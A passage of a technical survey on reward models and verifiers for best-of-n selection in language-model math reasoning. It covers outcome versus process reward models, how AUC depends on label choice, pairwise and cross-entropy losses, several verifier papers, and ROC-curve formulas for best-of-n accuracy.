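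On 500 held-out problems with 1,860 solutions each, best-of-n accuracy was 78.2% with the PRM and 72.4% with the ORM, while majority voting reached 69.6%. The PRM was ahead at every n, and its lead grew with n. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as n rose, much as it had for Cobbe and colleagues, but the PRM's did not. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 samples each, the PRM scored 72.9% and the ORM 63.8%. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three Advanced Placement exams in that set.

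These scores don't show that step labels caused the difference, because the two training sets were very different. The ORM learned from 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large as the PRM's. The PRM's annotators mostly saw wrong-answer solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly, which are especially informative. Solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning may also have hurt the ORM.

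Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with matched data. The large PRM took over the annotators' job, and smaller reward models trained on identical sets of solutions with different labels:

- final-answer labels, from the answer key;
- whole-solution labels, "correct" only if the large PRM accepted every step;
- step labels, from the large PRM, up to the first mistake.

With 500 solutions to choose from, the model trained on step labels was clearly the best at every training-set size. Whole-solution labels were noticeably better than final-answer labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which the large PRM can reject. The remaining gap between whole-solution and step labels exists because step labels show where the mistake is. On a hard problem where 95% of solutions fail, the label "wrong" adds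 little information, and a model that receives only this label has to infer which of many steps was at fault.

This also helps explain the near-tie on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues had about 80 times as many step labels as Uesato and colleagues. Lightman and colleagues' curves suggest that a small number of step labels gives about the same accuracy as a large number of outcome labels, which is what Uesato and colleagues found. The more capable base model is probably not the main reason the two studies' results differ, since step labels also did better in the experiment with small models. Harder problems may have contributed, but neither study varied difficulty and the number of labels separately.

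### Outcome verifiers in 14 subjects

Step labels are less useful when they are unreliable. Lee and colleagues compared ORMs and PRMs on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question and 14 subjects, including law and health. They built two versions of each, a classifier that outputs a score and a generative model that writes a critique before giving its verdict. In math, with the human labels from Lightman and colleagues, the PRM classifier beat the ORM classifier, as expected. On MMLU-Pro, the two classifiers were about equal, the generative ORM was best overall, and the generative PRM was not competitive.

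One likely reason is that a language model, not people, labelled the steps for MMLU-Pro. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the human step labels in math, the PRM classifier got much worse.

PRMs also have difficulty with long solutions. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, and rejects a solution if it rejects any step. A flawless solution then passes with probability 0.98ᵀ, where T is the number of steps. This is 82% for 10 steps and 45% for 40. An ORM makes one judgement per solution, so its errors need not build up in this way. In the experiments, the performance of PRMs fell more than that of ORMs as solutions got longer.

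PRMs also did especially badly on solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, which made up 15.3% of the ProcessBench solutions. A PRM is wrong to reject the ones that later correct the mistake, but right to reject the ones that reach the answer by luck. Lee and colleagues graded by final answer, so they counted both kinds of rejection against the PRM.

### AUC inherits its labels

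The same is true of AUC. Someone has to decide which solutions count as correct before computing it, and with final-answer labels the lucky ones go in with the sound ones. Let λ be the share of lucky solutions among those with the right answer. Since AUC is an average over pairs, it splits exactly (leaving ties aside):

AUC with final-answer labels = (1 − λ) · P(sound > wrong) + λ · P(lucky > wrong),

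where P(sound > wrong) is the chance that a random sound solution outscores a random one with a wrong answer, and P(lucky > wrong) is the same for a lucky solution. If the label "correct" goes only to sound solutions, the lucky ones move to the other side of the comparison. With μ as their share of all the solutions that now count as incorrect,

AUC with soundness labels = (1 − μ) · P(sound > wrong) + μ · P(sound > lucky).

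Suppose that of 100 solutions, 40 are sound, 10 are lucky and 50 have wrong answers, so λ = 1/5 and μ = 1/6. One verifier scores the reasoning and can't distinguish lucky solutions from wrong ones. Another scores only the answer and can't distinguish lucky solutions from sound ones. Suppose also that each verifier ranks the better solution higher in 95% of the pairs it can distinguish.

| Labels used for AUC | Verifier that judges reasoning | Verifier that judges answers |
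|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Soundness | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Which verifier looks better depends on the choice of labels. Grading best-of-n accuracy by final answer likewise favors verifiers that predict the final answer over those that find mistakes in the steps. Zhang and colleagues found an example when they trained one PRM on human step labels and another on automatic labels, which count a step as correct if a model can still reach the right answer from there. The PRM with automatic labels was slightly better at choosing among eight solutions (65.9% against 64.9%) but much worse at finding mistakes on ProcessBench (40.1 against 56.5). They also found that several published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They argue that selecting PRMs by best-of-n accuracy had made them more like ORMs.

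Purely random labelling errors do less harm to comparisons. Suppose a share α of the solutions labelled correct are really incorrect, a share β of those labelled incorrect are really correct, and the errors have nothing to do with the scores. Then

measured AUC = ½ + (1 − α − β)(true AUC − ½).

With α = β = 0.1, a true AUC of 0.95 is measured as 0.86. Random label errors shrink every verifier's AUC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the verifiers' order stays the same as long as α + β is below 1. Lucky solutions systematically favour verifiers that ignore the reasoning, so they are not random errors of this sort.

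*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports AUC for both kinds of label, though for written rules instead of math. Its models decide cases about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions, and must justify each decision. A justification is complete if it covers all the required rules, conditions and evidence and combines them properly. Completeness is stricter than soundness, since a justification can be incomplete even if every statement in it is true. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions had incomplete justifications.

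Zhao and colleagues trained three reward models from the same 9-billion-parameter base. The first two were trained on outcome labels. The first model's input was only the case and the decision, while the second's also included the reasoning. The third had the same input as the second but was trained on labels for complete justification.

| Reward model | AUC for correct decisions | AUC for complete justification, correct decisions only |
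|---|---|---|
| Outcome labels, no reasoning shown | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Outcome labels, reasoning shown | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Justification labels, reasoning shown | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The three models have nearly the same AUC for judging whether a decision is correct, and the model that never saw any reasoning reaches 0.90. They differ clearly only in their AUC for judging justifications. The best model's 0.69 on that measure may be somewhat too low, because the justification labels come from an automatic procedure that agreed with human reviewers 84.2% of the time.

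The better AUC for justifications improved selection only modestly. When choosing among 16 responses, the model with justification labels picked a complete justification 60.7% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the ORM that saw the reasoning. It picked a correct decision 82.5% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the ORM.

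## Later outcome verifiers and their training losses

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier to predict each solution's label, 1 or 0, with a squared-error loss. Later outcome reward models mostly use cross-entropy, which Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, describe as the prevalent approach. If s is the verifier's raw score for a solution and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts it to a probability, the loss is

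−log σ(s) for a correct solution, and −log(1 − σ(s)) for a wrong one.

Both losses apply to one solution at a time. Best-of-n only needs correct solutions to score above wrong ones for the same problem, and a loss on pairs of solutions optimizes that ranking more directly.

### Losses on pairs of solutions

Take a correct solution y⁺ and a wrong solution y⁻ to the same problem, and let Δ = s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) be the margin between their scores. Within-problem AUC is the share of such pairs with a positive margin, counting ties as half, so

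1 − AUC is the average of h(Δ) over pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, where Δ is the correct solution's score minus the incorrect solution's score, and h(Δ) is 1 if Δ < 0, ½ if Δ = 0 and 0 if Δ > 0.

Training can't minimise this directly. It works by nudging the model's parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, and a tiny nudge almost never changes the order of a pair, so h gives no direction to move in. The logistic loss replaces the step with a smooth slope:

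ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)).

It equals log 2, about 0.69, when the two scores are tied. Dividing by log 2 gives a curve that is never below h, and therefore

1 − AUC ≤ (average of ℓ) / log 2.

If training drives the pairwise loss to zero, AUC has to reach 1. Far from zero, though, the loss is a loose guide. Suppose a problem has one correct solution and ten wrong ones. Verifier A scores the correct solution 3 points above nine of the wrong ones and 10 points below the last, which gives an AUC of 0.9 and an average loss of 1.04. Verifier B scores it 1 point above seven of them and half a point below the other three. Its AUC is only 0.7, but its average loss is 0.51, because the logistic loss depends on how badly a pair is out of order and AUC doesn't. (Best-of-11 fails with both.)

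### What cross-entropy measures besides order

Adding 5 to the score of every solution to one problem doesn't change the margins between them, so the pairwise loss stays the same. Cross-entropy does change, because it depends on calibration as well as order and is lowest when σ(s) matches the actual chance that the solution is correct.

This means a verifier can lower its cross-entropy without learning anything useful for best-of-n. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time on one problem and 10% of the time on another, and the verifier scores each solution with the generator's accuracy on that problem. Its cross-entropy is 0.33, compared with 0.69 if it scored every solution 0.5. But all solutions to the same problem are tied, so the within-problem AUC is 0.5 and the pairwise loss is still 0.69.

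With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the choice of loss wouldn't affect selection. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities of whatever the verifier can detect in a solution, among the generator's correct and wrong solutions to that problem. The scores that minimise each loss are

- cross-entropy: s = log(p⁺/p⁻) + log(π/(1 − π));
- pairwise loss: s = log(p⁺/p⁻) + c, where c can be any number that is the same for all solutions to the problem.

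With unlimited data, a pairwise loss and a loss that trains scores as probabilities of correctness would give the same ranking within each problem. Real verifiers have limited data, so a pairwise loss might still help because it doesn't use any of that data to estimate how hard each problem is. But its scores can't be read as probabilities or compared between problems.

Cross-entropy doesn't guarantee calibrated scores in use either. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. If only 10% of a generator's solutions are correct, an ideal verifier trained on this balanced mixture gives a score of 0.5 to a solution that has a 10% chance of being correct. Balancing shifts every raw score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect AUC or best-of-n.

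### V-STaR

In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a math verifier on pairs of solutions. They first fine-tuned LLaMA2, an open model from Meta, on the GSM8K solutions. This generator wrote 16 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each one correct or wrong by its final answer. The researchers added the correct solutions to the generator's training data for the next round, and all 16 to the verifier's data. After three rounds, they paired correct solutions with wrong solutions to the same problem. A problem with 4 correct solutions out of 16 gives 4 × 12 = 48 pairs. A problem with 0 or 16 correct solutions gives no pairs, and its within-problem AUC is also undefined.

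The verifier's loss came from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for fine-tuning language models on human preferences. The verifier V is a language model that starts as a copy of a fine-tuned generator G, and the score of a solution is

s(x, y) = β log [V(y | x) / G(y | x)],

where V(y | x) and G(y | x) are the probabilities that the two models give to the whole text of the solution and β is a constant. G stays fixed. The loss is ℓ(Δ) with these scores, so training makes correct solutions more probable relative to wrong ones.

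At test time, however, Hosseini and colleagues ranked solutions by V(y | x) alone. Since log V = s/β + log G, solutions with the same s rank higher if they are more likely under G, an effect the training loss doesn't include. The loss is therefore a proxy for the AUC of s, but only a rough proxy for the AUC of V, the score used for selection.

The DPO verifier still selected well. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose with the number of candidates, up to about 16, while an ORM-style verifier trained on the same data selected poorly among more than four. This is weak evidence for pairwise losses in general, because the verifiers also computed their scores differently. The DPO verifier used the probability of the whole solution, and the ORM-style verifier used a separate prediction of correctness.

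Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues later found the opposite: DPO verifiers did worse than verifiers trained to answer "Yes" or "No", which were about as good as an ordinary cross-entropy classifier or slightly better. Arian Hosseini, the first author of *V-STaR*, was also responsible for the DPO baselines in this later paper, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the result. But in *HSRM*, training on order beat training on separate labels on GSM8K, so neither kind of loss has a settled advantage.

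### Verifiers that write out a check

An ordinary ORM scores a solution in a single pass. *Generative Verifiers* describes a verifier that can generate text before giving its score. The simplest version skips this step. Its prompt contains the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability that the next token is "Yes". Training is ordinary next-token prediction, with "Yes" as the target after correct solutions and "No" after wrong ones, so the loss is still cross-entropy, but computed on a word instead of the special output.

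The stronger version writes a step-by-step check before it answers. To get training examples, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, write checks of GSM8K solutions with a reference solution in view, and kept the checks whose verdict agreed with the final-answer label. The verifier then learned to write such checks without the reference. Because one check can go wrong, the verifier writes K of them, and the score is the average

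r(x, y) = (1/K) Σₖ p("Yes" | x, y, checkₖ), with K = 32.

In one test problem, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for the bundle. The solution takes 20% off $10 instead of $20. An ordinary ORM scored it 0.999, and the verifier with written checks scored it 0.0015.

With Gemini 1.0 Pro as the generator and a 9-billion-parameter verifier, best-of-n raised GSM8K accuracy from 73% to 93.4%. On MATH, which was not in the verifier's training data, the verifier matched the ordinary ORM's best-of-32 with only 5 solutions, 6.4 times fewer. This did not save computation, because the verifier wrote 32 checks for each solution, or 160 in total, while the ORM read each of its 32 solutions once.

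### A 2026 verifier with tools

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets the verifier take several turns and run Python code. The verifier checks each solution twice, once forwards from the premises to the conclusion and once backwards from the conclusion to what it requires. Each check ends in "True" or "False", and the score is the probability of "True", averaged over the two checks.

Training starts from Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and has two stages:

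1. A language model writes forward and backward checks of sampled solutions. The researchers keep those that reach the right verdict and fine-tune the verifier on 15,000 of them.
2. The verifier writes eight checks of the same solution and earns +1 for each right verdict and −1 for each wrong one. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful checks more likely. This stage uses another 50,000 examples.

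The reward in the second stage is for classification, and it doesn't favour calibrated scores. If the verifier answers "True" with probability p, and the chance that the solution is correct given what the verifier can tell is q, the expected reward is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

For any q above ½, this is largest at p = 1. A solution that is 70% likely to be correct and one that is 95% likely should therefore both get a confident "True", which loses the difference between them that best-of-n needs. Under cross-entropy, the best scores would be 0.7 and 0.95. Averaging over several checks can recover some of the difference if different checks of a doubtful solution give different verdicts. In the experiments, sampling more checks improved selection.

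All verifiers chose from the same 128 solutions per problem, written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Verifier | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 55.4% | 40.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 70.2% | 46.7% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 72.4% | 36.7% | 92.2% |
| AgentV-RL, from Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 53.3% | 93.3% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the lead over the process reward model there is two problems. The process reward model scored higher on GSM8K. The paper's headline figure is a 25.2-point improvement over the best ORM on MATH-500, but that compares against a reward model that scored 53.8%, and the lead over the 70-billion-parameter model in the table is 23.6 points. More importantly, the "ORMs" in this comparison were trained on preferences between responses rather than final-answer labels for math, so their low scores don't show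 that verifiers trained on such labels are obsolete.

Python accounts for a small part of the gain. Without it, the trained verifier still reached 77.4% on MATH-500.

The two checks together average 8,349 tokens per candidate, compared with 2,560 for a single check by the base model, so scoring 128 candidates takes about 1.07 million tokens per problem. The candidates were limited to 4,096 tokens each, or about 520,000 in total, so checking the solutions took at least twice as many tokens as writing them.

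### Coarse scores and ties

If a verifier gives only a yes-or-no verdict, or a mark out of five, many solutions end up with the same score. For plain verdicts with true positive rate T and false positive rate F, counting ties as half gives

AUC = ½(1 + T − F).

When several solutions tie for the top score, best-of-n picks one at random unless it has another way to break the tie. This is why the verifier with randomly flipped verdicts in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* lost so much accuracy despite an AUC of 0.90.

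Ties also affect how researchers estimate best-of-n accuracy. Instead of drawing k solutions again and again, Hosseini and colleagues sample N solutions once, sort them from highest to lowest score and compute

best-of-k = Σᵢ C(N − i − 1, k − 1) αᵢ / C(N, k), for i = 0 to N − k,

where αᵢ is 1 if the solution in place i is correct and 0 otherwise. The weight on αᵢ is the chance that solution i is the best of a random k. The formula assumes no two scores are equal. When some are, replacing each α in a tied group with the group's share of correct solutions gives the right average for random tie-breaking.

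Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, measured how common ties are, though on coding-agent tasks rather than math. Their verifier is Gemini 2.5 Flash with no extra training. A prompt shows it two attempts at the same task and asks for a score for each. When they used only the likeliest score, 26.7% of pairs were tied, and averaging 16 repeats brought this down to 5.5%. There were no ties at all when they used the expected score,

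Σ_g p(g) · g,

where p(g) is the model's probability of giving the score g. A model that is split between 4 and 5 then gets 4.5 instead of being rounded to one or the other.

For one pair, they repeated the comparison 100 times.

| Score | Right order | Tied | Wrong order | Right, with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest score, 1–5 | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56% |
| Expected score, 1–5 | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69% |
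| Expected score, 1–20 | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77% |

The coarse judge never ranked the pair in the wrong order, but it nearly always gave both the same score. The finer scores contain information that rounding had removed, along with some noise.

Repeating a check is the other way to break ties. If T = 0.8 and F = 0.2, a single verdict has an AUC of 0.80, and the average of three verdicts with independent errors has an AUC of 0.94. The gain is smaller in practice because the same errors tend to recur across repeated checks. With expected scores, going from 1 evaluation to 16 raised Kwok and colleagues' pairwise accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%.

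### Scoring all the candidates together

That prompt contains two attempts, so the score of one can depend on the other. In March 2026, Kim and colleagues introduced the Multi-Sequence Verifier (MSV), which lets each score depend on the whole set of candidates.

The generator first writes N solutions, and MSV takes the generator's internal activations at the final-answer tokens of each one. A single transformer layer combines these activations within each solution, among solutions that share an answer, and across the full set. MSV then adds the share of solutions that agree with each answer and computes a raw score for every solution. It averages the raw scores of solutions with equivalent answers and converts the average to a probability. The training loss is cross-entropy on the final-answer labels.

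The averaging step is designed to give all solutions with the same final answer the same score. These solutions are either all correct or all wrong, so the resulting ties never involve a pair that AUC counts.

Kim and colleagues compare MSV with two verifiers that score each solution alone. One is a probe, a small network that reads the activations at the last token of the answer. The other is MSV itself, trained and run on one solution at a time. To calculate calibration error, they sort the solutions into ten bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the share of correct solutions in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of solutions in each bin. The AIME problems are a sample of 448 from the 1983 to 2024 contests.

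| Generator and test | Verifier | AUC | Calibration error | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME | Probe | 0.967 | 0.048 | 61.2% |
| | MSV, one solution | 0.975 | 0.069 | 60.5% |
| | MSV, 64 solutions | 0.990 | 0.037 | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | Probe | 0.953 | 0.063 | 52.2% |
| | MSV, one solution | 0.956 | 0.044 | 45.5% |
| | MSV, 64 solutions | 0.986 | 0.064 | 53.6% |
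| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH | Probe | 0.786 | 0.098 | 23.9% |
| | MSV, one solution | 0.729 | 0.094 | 16.7% |
| | MSV, 64 solutions | 0.951 | 0.043 | 37.8% |

Improvements in the three measures only partly coincide. Scoring 64 solutions jointly gives the best AUC and the best selection with every generator, and the lowest calibration error with two of the three. But with Qwen3-1.7B, the one-solution MSV has a slightly higher AUC and a lower calibration error than the probe, yet selects a correct solution for about 30 fewer problems. That lowers best-of-64 accuracy by nearly 7 points, far more than the variation between training runs, while the differences in AUC and calibration error are within that variation.

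With the main generator, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the one-solution MSV had an AUC of 0.893 on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, and the probe had 0.902. When the number of candidates rose from 16 to 64, accuracy with the probe rose from 50.4% to 51.1%, while accuracy with the one-solution MSV fell from 49.0% to 46.3%. A few wrong solutions with very high scores could cause this drop while barely changing AUC.

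For the joint MSV, within-problem AUC shows exactly whether best-of-64 selection can succeed. All correct solutions to a problem share one score, so selection succeeds only if every wrong solution scores lower. That requires an AUC of exactly 1, or no wrong solutions at all. If one of 60 wrong solutions scores higher, the AUC is still 0.983, but selection picks a wrong solution. The AUCs in the table, however, are pooled over all problems, and they don't reflect problems for which the generator never found the answer.

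Much of the benefit of joint scoring comes from agreement between answers. With Qwen3-1.7B, adding weighted voting to the one-solution MSV raised its accuracy from 45.5% to 52.9%, close to the joint version's 53.6%. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the one-solution MSV with weighted voting reached 29.5%, well short of the joint version's 37.8%, so the joint verifier had learned something in that case that voting doesn't provide.

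Joint scoring also adds little computation, since the generator has already computed the activations. MSV scored 16 finished solutions in 0.006 seconds. GenSelect, which prompts a language model to choose among the 16, took about 130 seconds and was less accurate on AIME (35.6% against 46.2%) when that model was the 1.5-billion-parameter generator.

### AUC when scores depend on the other candidates

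A joint verifier scores a solution differently depending on the other candidates. The simplest example scores each solution by the share of candidates with the same final answer. For Beth's problem, the same solution ending in 6 scores 1/4 when the candidates' answers are 3, 3, 3 and 6, and 3/4 when they are 6, 6, 6 and 3.

AUC still has a clear meaning if its definition includes the set: N solutions to a problem are scored together, and correct solutions are compared only with wrong ones from the same set. Pairs from different sets are less informative because best-of-n never compares scores across sets. The resulting AUC depends on the verifier, the generator and N. On Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad problems, Kim and colleagues report a pooled AUC of 0.899 for MSV with 4 solutions, 0.911 with 16 and 0.929 with 64, training a separate verifier for each size. Agreement among 64 answers,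 without any verifier, has an AUC of 0.851 on the same problems, so a joint score can have a high AUC even if the verifier doesn't judge the reasoning well.

It also means that Hosseini and colleagues' formula cannot give best-of-16 accuracy from a single ranking of 64 solutions scored together. Removing 48 candidates would change the scores of the remaining 16, so the verifier has to score each smaller set separately.

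## How AUC fixes best-of-two accuracy and why larger n needs the whole ROC curve

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that the generator's base accuracy π and the verifier's ROC curve on a problem exactly determine best-of-n accuracy on that problem. This holds for verifiers that, unlike MSV, score each solution on its own. With two samples, the only feature of the curve that matters is the area under it (AUC). With three or more, verifiers with the same AUC can give very different accuracies. The results apply to one problem at a time, since π and the curve vary between problems.

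### Two samples

Draw two solutions to the same problem. With probability π² both are correct and best-of-two can't fail. With probability (1 − π)² both are wrong and it can't succeed. In the remaining cases, which have probability 2π(1 − π), there is one of each, and best-of-two succeeds if the correct one scores higher. The probability of that is the AUC, by definition. So

best-of-2 accuracy = π² + 2π(1 − π)·AUC.

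Subtracting π gives the improvement over a single sample:

gain = π(1 − π)(2·AUC − 1).

If π is 0.3 on the problem about Beth's cookies and the AUC is 0.8, accuracy rises from 30% to 42.6%. A perfect verifier would reach 51%. Each extra 0.01 of AUC adds 0.42 percentage points here, and at most half a point for any π. On a problem that the generator solves 5% of the time, it adds about a tenth of a point.

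The gain is positive whenever the AUC is above 0.5, as *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* also points out.

### One correct solution among many wrong ones

Suppose a set of candidates has one correct solution and k wrong ones. The correct one outscores any particular wrong one with probability AUC, but the probability that it outscores all k is generally not AUC^k. That formula would hold if the k comparisons were independent, but they all involve the same correct solution. If its score is very high, it is likely to outscore all the wrong ones.

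Let q be the share of the generator's wrong solutions that a given correct solution outscores. It beats k random wrong solutions with probability q^k. Some correct solutions have a high q and others a low one, and the average of q is the AUC. The chance of winning is therefore the average of q^k, and

AUC^k ≤ chance of winning ≤ AUC.

The upper limit holds because q^k is never larger than q. The lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality. Because q^k is convex, its average is at least the k-th power of the average of q.

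With an AUC of 0.9 and k = 7, the chance that a correct solution outscores all the wrong ones is between 0.48 and 0.90. It is 0.48 if every correct solution outscores exactly 90% of the wrong ones, and 0.90 if nine in ten correct solutions outscore all the wrong ones and the tenth outscores none. With 31 wrong solutions, the range widens to between 0.04 and 0.90, and the verifier with randomly flipped verdicts, which also had an AUC of 0.90, has a chance of about 0.27.

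The ROC curve gives the exact value. Dorner and colleagues build on an idea they credit to Adam Scherlis, who generalised AUC in 2021 from pairs of items to larger groups. For one correct solution against k wrong ones, the generalised AUC is

k ∫₀¹ T(F)·(1 − F)^(k−1) dF.

The correct solution is selected if it scores above the highest-scoring of the k wrong solutions. If the threshold is set at that highest wrong score and F is the false positive rate there, this happens with probability T(F). The other factor, k(1 − F)^(k−1), is the probability density of F.

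With k = 1 this is the ordinary AUC, which weights every part of the curve equally. With k = 7, the part where F is below 0.1 has 52% of the weight, and the right half has less than 1%. Even if a verifier improved a great deal in the right half, by getting better at recognising hopeless solutions, it would hardly select the correct solution more often.

### Accuracy for any n

In practice, the number of correct solutions among n samples is random, so Dorner and colleagues compute the chance of success for each possible number and average the results. A shorter argument gives the same formula.

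Take one of the n samples and ask how likely it is to be a wrong solution that wins. It is wrong with probability 1 − π. Let F be the share of wrong solutions that outscore it. Because it is itself a random wrong solution, F is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Any other sample can score lower than it in two ways, by being wrong and lower or by being correct and lower, and the total probability is

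ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F)).

All n − 1 other samples score lower with probability ψ(F)^(n−1). Averaging over F, and multiplying by n because any of the samples could be the wrong winner, gives the chance of failure. Therefore

best-of-n accuracy = 1 − (1 − π)·n·∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF.

A perfect verifier has T(F) = 1 everywhere, and the formula reduces to coverage, 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ. A useless one has T(F) = F, and the formula gives π for every n. With n = 2, T appears in the integral only to the first power, so the area under the curve determines the accuracy for a given π. With n = 3, the integral contains T² and F·T, and two curves with the same area can have different integrals of both terms.

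The same calculation works from the side of the correct solutions. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives it in terms of scores:

best-of-n accuracy = n·π·E[H(Y)^(n−1)],

where Y is the score of a random correct solution, H(Y) is the chance that a single sample scores below Y, and E stands for the average over correct solutions. H is the same quantity as ψ, written as a function of the score instead of the false positive rate.

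Iyengar also has a version for coarse scores, which is easier to use by hand. Suppose the scores fall into levels, numbered from the lowest up. Let R_b be the chance that a sample is at level b or lower, and c_b the share of correct solutions among the samples at level b. Then

best-of-n accuracy = Σ_b (R_bⁿ − R_{b−1}ⁿ)·c_b.

The bracketed term is the probability that b is the highest level any of the n samples reaches. Best-of-n then picks at random among the samples at that level, and the pick is correct with probability c_b. Dorner and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random number to each score. This joins neighbouring points of the ROC curve with straight lines, so their formula still applies.

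### Two verifiers with an AUC of 0.80

Keep π at 0.3 and compare three verifiers:

- Verifier A puts 60% of correct solutions above every wrong one, and scores the other 40% just like wrong ones.
- Verifier B scores all correct solutions like the top 40% of wrong ones.
- Verifier C is like A, but puts only 30% of correct solutions above every wrong one.

The AUC of A is 0.6 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.80. With B, a correct solution always outscores the bottom 60% of wrong solutions and outscores half of the others, so the AUC is also 0.6 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.80. The AUC of C is 0.65.

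With A, a sample has an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6) of being a correct solution in the top group. If any of the n samples is, best-of-n succeeds. If none is, it picks at random from the remaining kind of sample, of which 12 in 82 are correct. Adding up the two cases gives

A: 1 − 0.7 × 0.82^(n−1).

With B, a sample is in the upper group with probability 0.58, made up of 0.30 for correct solutions and 0.28 for wrong ones. The other 0.42 is all wrong. Once any sample is in the upper group, the pick is correct with probability 0.30/0.58, or about 0.517:

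B: 0.517 × (1 − 0.42ⁿ).

C works like A with half as many correct solutions at the top:

C: 1 − 0.7 × 0.91^(n−1).

| Verifier | AUC | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 | n = 8 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 30.0% | 42.6% | 52.9% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 82.6% | 99.9% |
| B | 0.80 | 30.0% | 42.6% | 47.9% | 50.1% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| C | 0.65 | 30.0% | 36.3% | 42.0% | 47.3% | 52.0% | 63.8% | 96.2% |
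| Perfect | 1.00 | 30.0% | 51.0% | 65.7% | 76.0% | 83.2% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

A and B have the same AUC, so they are tied at n = 2. They are 5 points apart at n = 3 and 31 points apart at n = 8. C has a much lower AUC than B but overtakes it at n = 5.

B is good at filtering out bad solutions, but it can't distinguish correct ones from plausible but incorrect ones. After a handful of samples, the upper group almost always contains at least one solution, and drawing more samples leaves the choice close to a coin flip. A and C give low scores to many correct solutions, but this matters little for best-of-n, which needs only one correct solution to score above all the incorrect ones.

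Best-of-8 accuracy can vary more than A and B show. With an AUC of 0.80 and π = 0.3, it can be anywhere from 29.0% to 88.9%. It is lowest, and worse than the accuracy of a single sample, when 20% of wrong solutions outscore every correct one and the other 80% score below every correct one. The highest accuracy occurs when 80% of correct solutions outscore every wrong one and the rest score below all of them.

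### The ceiling at very large n

As n grows, ψ(F)^(n−1) becomes negligible except where ψ is almost 1, which is at the far left of the ROC curve. Best-of-n accuracy at large n therefore depends on T(0), the share of correct solutions that outscore every wrong solution the generator could write.

If T(0) is positive, accuracy tends to 1, because sooner or later one of those solutions turns up. This is the case for A and C. If T(0) is zero, the slope of the curve at the origin, T′(0), determines the limit. Near the origin T(F) ≈ T′(0)·F, so

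ψ(F) ≈ 1 − [(1 − π) + π·T′(0)]·F,

and the integral times n tends to 1 divided by the square bracket. The accuracy therefore tends to

T′(0)·π / (T′(0)·π + 1 − π).

The slope is a likelihood ratio that compares how often correct and wrong solutions get the very highest scores. Multiplying the odds that a random sample is correct, π/(1 − π), by the slope gives the odds that the winner is correct. B's slope of 1/0.4 = 2.5 turns odds of 3 to 7 into 7.5 to 7, a 51.7% chance that the winner is correct.

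Hard problems need far steeper curves. Reaching 99% accuracy in the limit requires a slope of about 230 when π is 0.3 and about 9,800 when π is 0.01. Both slopes look like a vertical line on an ordinary ROC plot.

Iyengar describes the limit as the share of correct solutions at the top of the score range. This description also covers a case that Dorner and colleagues' theorem leaves out, where the slope at the origin is infinite. If the scores of correct and wrong solutions follow bell curves of the same width, with the correct ones centred higher, then T(0) is zero, but a solution with a high enough score is almost certainly correct, so accuracy tends to 1, though slowly. *Tail Competition* shows that for bell-shaped scores the error shrinks no faster than roughly a power of n, while the error of a perfect verifier shrinks exponentially.

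### When more samples lower accuracy

Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-n accuracy can't fall as n grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. The slope at any threshold is the likelihood ratio at that score, and the threshold falls from left to right. So if the curve is concave, a solution with a higher score is never less likely to be correct.

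An extra sample changes the choice only if it scores higher than the current winner. If a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct, the change can't lower accuracy on average.

Their proof uses a neat formula. For a concave curve made of straight pieces,

best-of-n accuracy = 1 − (1 − π)·Σᵢ wᵢ·xᵢ^(n−1),

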